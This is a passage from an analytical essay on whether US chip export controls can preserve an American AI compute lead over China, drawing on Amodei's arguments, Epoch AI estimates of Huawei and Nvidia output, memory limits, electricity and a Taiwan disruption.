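McGuire estimated the effects of Nvidia selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029, and would roughly double the compute available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000 in the first year, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then in operation.

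Even in this scenario, no Chinese company would get a million H200s in 2026. But four would each have nearly 1.9 million by the end of 2027, so the sales would have brought them close to Amodei's threshold within the period he thought critical.

Actual sales were far smaller than in McGuire's scenario. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October would pay for about 120,000 chips, or 4% of the number in the scenario, if each chip cost the $20,000 that Amodei's figures for DeepSeek imply. Many of the chips Washington approved were still in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 in November.

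Sales stayed low partly because Beijing restricted imports, including those of the H200, which is much faster than the H20 that China rejected in 2025. NDTV attributes the H200 restrictions to Beijing's wish to develop a Chinese chip industry. McGuire had thought the H20 rejection was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but that seems less likely the longer it refuses good chips.

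So Beijing's own restrictions, like American controls, can keep millions of chips out of China, at least for a year. But Beijing can lift them at any time, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba clearly want the chips. If both governments lifted their restrictions, McGuire's scenario would become much more plausible.

### Why the gap in models has stayed small

Critics point out that Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and have come closer by some measures, while Washington has tightened the controls. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six months and the American advantage in computing power at about 16 to 1.

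One reply is that the lag would be much longer if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that without that learning the lag would be 13 to 14 months. It calls this learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, cheaper versions of the same training data, and stolen secrets.

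If this estimate is right, copying shortens China's lag by about seven months. By the lag formula with 15-fold growth, a fivefold increase in training compute would have the same effect. Halving China's compute lengthens the lag by only about three months. Stopping the copying would therefore extend the American lead more than the controls have so far, though nobody has shown how to stop most of it.

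Amodei accepts part of this. In a July 2026 post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*, he wrote that distillation lets China "partially evade chip bans" and can bring its models to within a few months of American ones. In January 2025 he had taken no position on whether DeepSeek used distillation, and his argument did not address copying.

Stealing models would be faster than distilling them. A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China and several other countries could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately, so no unipolar world would exist. The commenter charitably read Amodei as meaning that China still wouldn't have enough chips to run the stolen models at a competitive scale.

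That answer is weaker than it seems. Amodei described very powerful AI to ChinaTalk as a country of 10 million geniuses. In the earlier example, a million Huawei chips could run up to about 4 million AI workers using the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. A stolen model might need much more compute to run, but China could probably still run a great many copies. Both countries would then have the AI, and the United States would have more of it, which is a bipolar world by Amodei's definition.

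### Whether the controls push China to make its own chips

Nvidia argues that whenever it can't sell chips in China, Huawei gains customers and gets better at making chips. If so, the controls hold China back now but make it a stronger rival later.

Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought that was too late to matter. Anthropic adds that China launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, so it would be building its own industry even without them. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support this, because China kept trying to replace Nvidia even when it could buy Nvidia's better chips.

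But the controls can speed up a programme that began without them. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, even if they are worse. The reply also depends on Amodei's forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives by 2028, it hardly matters who has the better chip factories in 2037. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls will have slowed China down well before the years that matter most, and may have helped it during those years. Amodei has said he would oppose the sales even on a much longer timeline, because China is determined to make its own chips and American ones would only help it in the meantime.

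### Whether a bipolar world would favour China

Amodei's fear of a bipolar world depends on China's advantages outside AI, especially its industrial base. But if manufacturing can decide the outcome when both sides have equal AI, it should also matter when one side is a few months ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, and why the argument omits energy, minerals, engineers and alliances.

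Amodei answers that AI this powerful would outweigh everything else. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The comparison may be fair for a three-year lag, but researchers have measured lags of well under one year, and Anthropic itself hopes for a lead of one to two years. With a lead of a few months, the United States would probably still have to worry about Chinese factories.

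Those factories would not necessarily give China the advantage either. The United States has industrial allies such as Japan and South Korea, and it could probably run several times as many copies of the AI than China could. Amodei doesn't weigh these advantages against China's in his essay. He wrote only that China could take a commanding lead, and his evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

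A unipolar world has dangers of its own. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. If China expected to face overwhelming American AI, it might take greater risks to prevent that. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* rejects the choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world because other outcomes are possible.

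Amodei reasonably answers the security dilemma by arguing that a close race is dangerous too. If the two countries are level, neither can slow down to make its AI safe without falling behind. He told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months of it on safety and still be ahead. This is a better argument for the controls than the one about military power, because it holds even if the lead is temporary. But it depends on American companies using the time for safety, and they also compete with one another.

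### What Anthropic and Nvidia stand to gain

The companies on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers whose models are often cheaper, so slowing them down helps its sales. It filed a draft for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also loses few sales to the controls because it already refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf. And it needs enormous numbers of chips, so it benefits when fewer go to China.

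Nvidia has a financial interest in looser export controls, since China once brought in up to a quarter of its revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* notes that Anthropic's support for stronger controls also put it at odds with Microsoft.

### How Amodei's claim changed in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei still wanted the same export controls but expected less from them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and said that blocking them was perhaps the most important single action available. But he expected the controls to slow autocracies for only "a few years". He explained in a footnote that a longer delay was impossible because they would eventually build their own chips.

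Anthropic's *2028* made a more modest version of the claim in May. In its better scenario, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, and China matches America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. In its worse scenario, China is only a few months behind. China gets very powerful AI in both, so the controls affect only when that happens. Anthropic also warned that a country could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster.

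By July, Amodei was arguing that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". This claim is about which country is ahead, and it could be true in a bipolar world.

The newer claim fits the evidence better. If the aim is a longer lead, relative shares of compute are the right figures to cite, and the argument no longer depends on an unexplained threshold of millions of chips. But the newer claim is also weaker, because a lead of a year or two would give the United States time, and Amodei would still have to show that the country could turn that time into a lasting advantage.

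In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow down so that safety work could keep up. He still wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access.

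The last stage of his plan needs China's cooperation. Anthropic argued in May that a large American lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, but Beijing's first response was discouraging. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of "fearmongering". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a plan to contain China.

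## How long a compute advantage can last

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that the United States will keep its compute lead only while its companies get most of the new chips. They very probably will through 2028, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory to build AI chips in large numbers. The 2030s are much harder to predict, because China may have its own memory and chipmaking equipment by then, and American companies may run short of electricity or money.

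### Why old chips soon count for little

If the world's stock of compute triples every year, a country's share of it can change quickly, because the stock from two years ago is only one ninth of today's. Suppose a country has 9% of the stock and gets 20% of the new supply. If the world starts with 100 units of compute, the country has 9. In the first year the world adds 200 units and the country gets 40, so it has 49 out of 300, or 16%. In the second year the world adds 600 and the country gets 120, so it has 169 out of 900, or 19%.

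In general:

share after *t* years = *f* + (*s* − *f*) ÷ *G*^*t*

Here *s* is the country's share of the stock at the start, *f* is its share of new supply and *G* is the factor by which the stock grows each year. The country's share of the stock moves towards *f* but never passes it. The formula doesn't account for chips wearing out, which would make the share change faster.

Actual growth has been close to this example. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Their growth then slowed to the 2.5-fold a year mentioned earlier, a doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at that pace, the stock will soon grow 2.5-fold a year too.

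| Yearly growth of the stock | Share at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9% | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| 2.5-fold | 9% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| 1.5-fold | 9% | 13% | 15% | 17% |

The country gets 20% of new supply in every row. It catches up more slowly when the stock of chips grows only 1.5-fold a year, so a slowdown in chip buying would help whichever country already has the most chips keep its lead.

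China's share of new supply is currently lower than its share of the stock. The estimates by ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress imply that Chinese firms gained about 1.8 million H100e in 2026, including smuggled and rented chips. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold from 20 million H100e that year, Chinese firms gained about 6% of the new supply, and China's share of the stock would have fallen from 14% to about 9%. The fall would be smaller if the 14% was too high.

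### How much each Chinese chip can do

Chinese firms could raise their share of new supply by making more chips themselves. Huawei's output depends on how fast each chip is, how many working processors its factories produce and how much memory it can get.

A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on it. The best factories print them with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that export controls keep out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower, costs more and risks more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Both manufacturers will improve, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips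 to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

Huawei can compensate by making its chips bigger, but a larger die, or piece of silicon, is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres working would leave only 12% of chips of 800 square millimetres working. Huawei's 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and by the same calculation about 18% of dies that size would work. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 square millimetres, a size at which about 35% would work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more working ones from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print chips.

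The Ascend 950's smaller dies make it a slower chip. It has about half the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, while the 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H100. Huawei plans to double the speed of each generation until 2028, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia is doing the same with denser silicon, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. McGuire also gives a factor of 17, but both figures come from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, which may slip.

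Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will use LogicFolding in phone chips first and in AI chips only from 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked AI chips in 2028.

The number of processors is a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of them went to Huawei's AI chips, they would yield tens of millions of dies a year. Phone chips take much of that capacity, so *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, considers smaller allocations. Huawei could get enough processors for 1.2 million AI chips in 2027 with a quarter of the capacity and very poor yields, or for more than 6 million with half the capacity and half the dies working.

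### Why memory is the tightest limit

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia's 2026 output would exceed the world's total stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone,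 more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the year.

Huawei gets to 1.5 million chips by using every kind of memory it can find:

- 750,000 chips have slower memory that isn't HBM and are best at reading prompts.
- 430,000 have HBM from the foreign stockpile or from smuggling in 2025.
- 240,000 have Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 have HBM smuggled in 2026.

Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. That would be double the equivalent share for 2026, when the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are worth about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. The 4% figure isn't comparable because it isn't limited to chips with Chinese HBM.

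| Year and memory supply | Huawei (H100e) | Nvidia (H100e) | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory | 880,000 | 23 million | about 26 times |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | nearly 200 times |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 100 times |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 9 times |

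The advantage in the Chinese-HBM rows is the product of two ratios. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to drop to 11 by 2028 because China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. But Nvidia's newer chips will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so the total advantage will only halve. After 2028, slow chips will increasingly hold Huawei back, even if memory becomes plentiful.

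Huawei does better if we measure output by memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model generates long answers. By that measure, its output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Chinese companies may not pay more for bandwidth. If the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides about as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300.

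### What could make the forecasts wrong

A forecast based on a memory shortage has already been wrong once. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis expected a lack of HBM to limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000, largely from stockpiled and smuggled parts. The stockpile can't help Huawei again once it is used up, but smuggling might continue. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. Still, smuggling would have to become enormous to change the conclusion, because the last row of the table requires more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in a single year.

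The forecast also assumes that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Goujon and colleagues say CXMT has not proven that it can meet its HBM plans, although its stock market listing in July 2026 will help to pay for them. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering in August 2026, could slow CXMT down by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing the advanced machines already in Chinese factories. Without maintenance, those machines would gradually fail. China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, magnets and other materials that equipment makers need.

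Huawei is also only part of China's chip industry. Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese chip designers will take 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If their chips are as good as Huawei's, China's total output would be about one and a half times Huawei's. Two million chips without HBM, each as fast as the Ascend 950, would add another million H100e. These corrections matter for China's own supply, but even together they would leave it at only 2–3% of Nvidia's output.

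Better software could make Chinese chips more useful than expected from their peak speed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. As more Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find and fix such problems, but software can't multiply output a hundredfold.

In an optimistic scenario for China, by 2030 its memory makers could use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. It is at least 12 times what Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese HBM, so Huawei's output would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 or more each year. Epoch AI calls its 2030 calculation far rougher than its other estimates.

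### Horinger and other Chinese data centres

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes the chips and owns the site, so it doesn't have to compete with other customers for them.

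The Horinger site should reach 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2028. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, Horinger would be less than 3% as large as the largest site by then.

A campus larger than Horinger, in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips, which ByteDance may own and use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027, which would keep the campus at roughly its current share of the record, a little over a tenth. China's best sites may therefore not be falling behind as quickly as Horinger is.

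TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference rather than training. They would provide about 80,000 H100e of compute, roughly as much as Horinger. They would take half the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them.

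### Whether electricity could reverse the lead

China has much more spare electricity than the United States. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could power 280 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, more than double the American figure. Its many coal plants run less than half the time, so it can get more power from them without building anything. American companies face long waits for grid connections, permits, transformers and gas turbines.

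Chinese chips are less energy-efficient, which offsets much of this advantage. Huawei's large system based on the 910C needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. If that ratio lasts, 280 gigawatts in China would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia chips. Goujon and colleagues conclude that China would still have enough power to match American compute in 2030. The ratio may get worse, however, if Nvidia's Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, as the company claims.

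China won't be able to use most of this electricity unless it gets far more chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. At that rate, even the 12 to 18 million H100e in the optimistic scenario for 2030 would need only 25 to 38 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

Electricity could become a constraint sooner in the United States. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of those chips at over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, Nvidia's output in 2028 would need nearly 70 gigawatts, about half of what the United States could supply to AI by 2030. If Nvidia's Rubin chips are as efficient as the company claims, the same output would need about 12 gigawatts. More efficient chips could therefore postpone the shortage by several years, unless companies respond by buying more of them.

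American companies can also build abroad. Companies have announced nearly 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in India since 2025, though many may never open. The host government would have some control over the chips, even if American firms owned them.

### What would happen if Taiwan stopped making chips

A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off the United States' main source of new chips almost immediately. Chinese firms would lose imported and smuggled chips too, but SMIC's factories are in China and could keep running if they still had equipment and materials. Forecasts of a lasting American lead generally assume that TSMC will keep producing chips. The scenario in the AI Futures Project's essay on the American lead, for example, doesn't include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

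Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. The estimate comes from tracing chips through each country's whole economy, including the effects of a Taiwan crisis, so it doesn't measure which country's AI industry would suffer more.

If TSMC stopped production, the stock of existing AI chips would matter again. The five largest American owners had the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would take Huawei 16 years to produce at its 2026 pace. If TSMC had stopped then, the United States would have kept its lead for years, although its AI companies could hardly have grown. A halt in the 2030s would be more dangerous, because Chinese factories might be producing over ten times as many chips and continuing to expand while American supply did not grow.

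### Whether American companies can keep spending

According to Goujon and colleagues, American firms spent five times as much as Chinese firms on data-centre infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. McGuire's sevenfold ratio covers only the leading cloud companies, and he cites a Goldman Sachs projection that it will rise to ninefold by 2027. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese firms pay 60% more for the same compute, so spending ten times as much would buy American firms 16 times the compute.

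The gap is partly due to the chip shortage, so it could shrink quickly if Chinese firms could buy more chips. It could also shrink if American firms had trouble funding their expansion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to build faster.

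Companies can keep buying more compute each year for a while, but not at the current rate of growth. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls 40% a year. To buy 2.5 times as much compute each year, companies would still have to spend 50% more each year, or more than seven times as much after five years. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly increase their share of the world's compute for a few years, but that further growth "would require an economic transformation".

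If American spending plateaued, existing chips would stay important for longer, which would help the United States. But China's share of new chips would grow if its own supply kept rising. If China starts with 6% of new chips and its supply triples each year while everyone else's stays flat, its share will reach 16% after one year and 36% after two. Chinese factories couldn't triple their output every year with the memory they have now, but the optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes even faster growth.

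### Why the answer depends on when powerful AI arrives

The AI Futures Project expected the American and Chinese shares of compute to stay about the same through 2027. It forecasts that AI will take over its own development in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC is still trying to catch up. On that schedule, China's electricity and future factories would come too late to matter. The evidence on new chips supports this, since China's share of compute has probably been falling.

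The group also accepts that its argument depends on when the decisive period comes. It agrees that "China will be in a strong position" if AI progress is slower and that period comes in the 2030s, but argues that stronger export controls could change this. It thinks America's lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 under weak enforcement but last until 2035 and beyond under strict enforcement.

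China looks unlikely to match the United States in compute by 2030. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes far fewer chips in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2028. To draw level by 2030, China would need large imports or a collapse in American growth.

How long the advantage lasts after 2030 depends on growth rates that nobody can forecast well. Suppose Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2030 and triples its output every year after that. If Nvidia's output levels off at 100 million H100e a year in 2028, Huawei's annual output passes it in 2032. If Nvidia instead doubles its output each year until 2030 and then increases it by half each year, Huawei doesn't catch up until about 2035. China might not be able to keep tripling output without its own extreme ultraviolet machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030.
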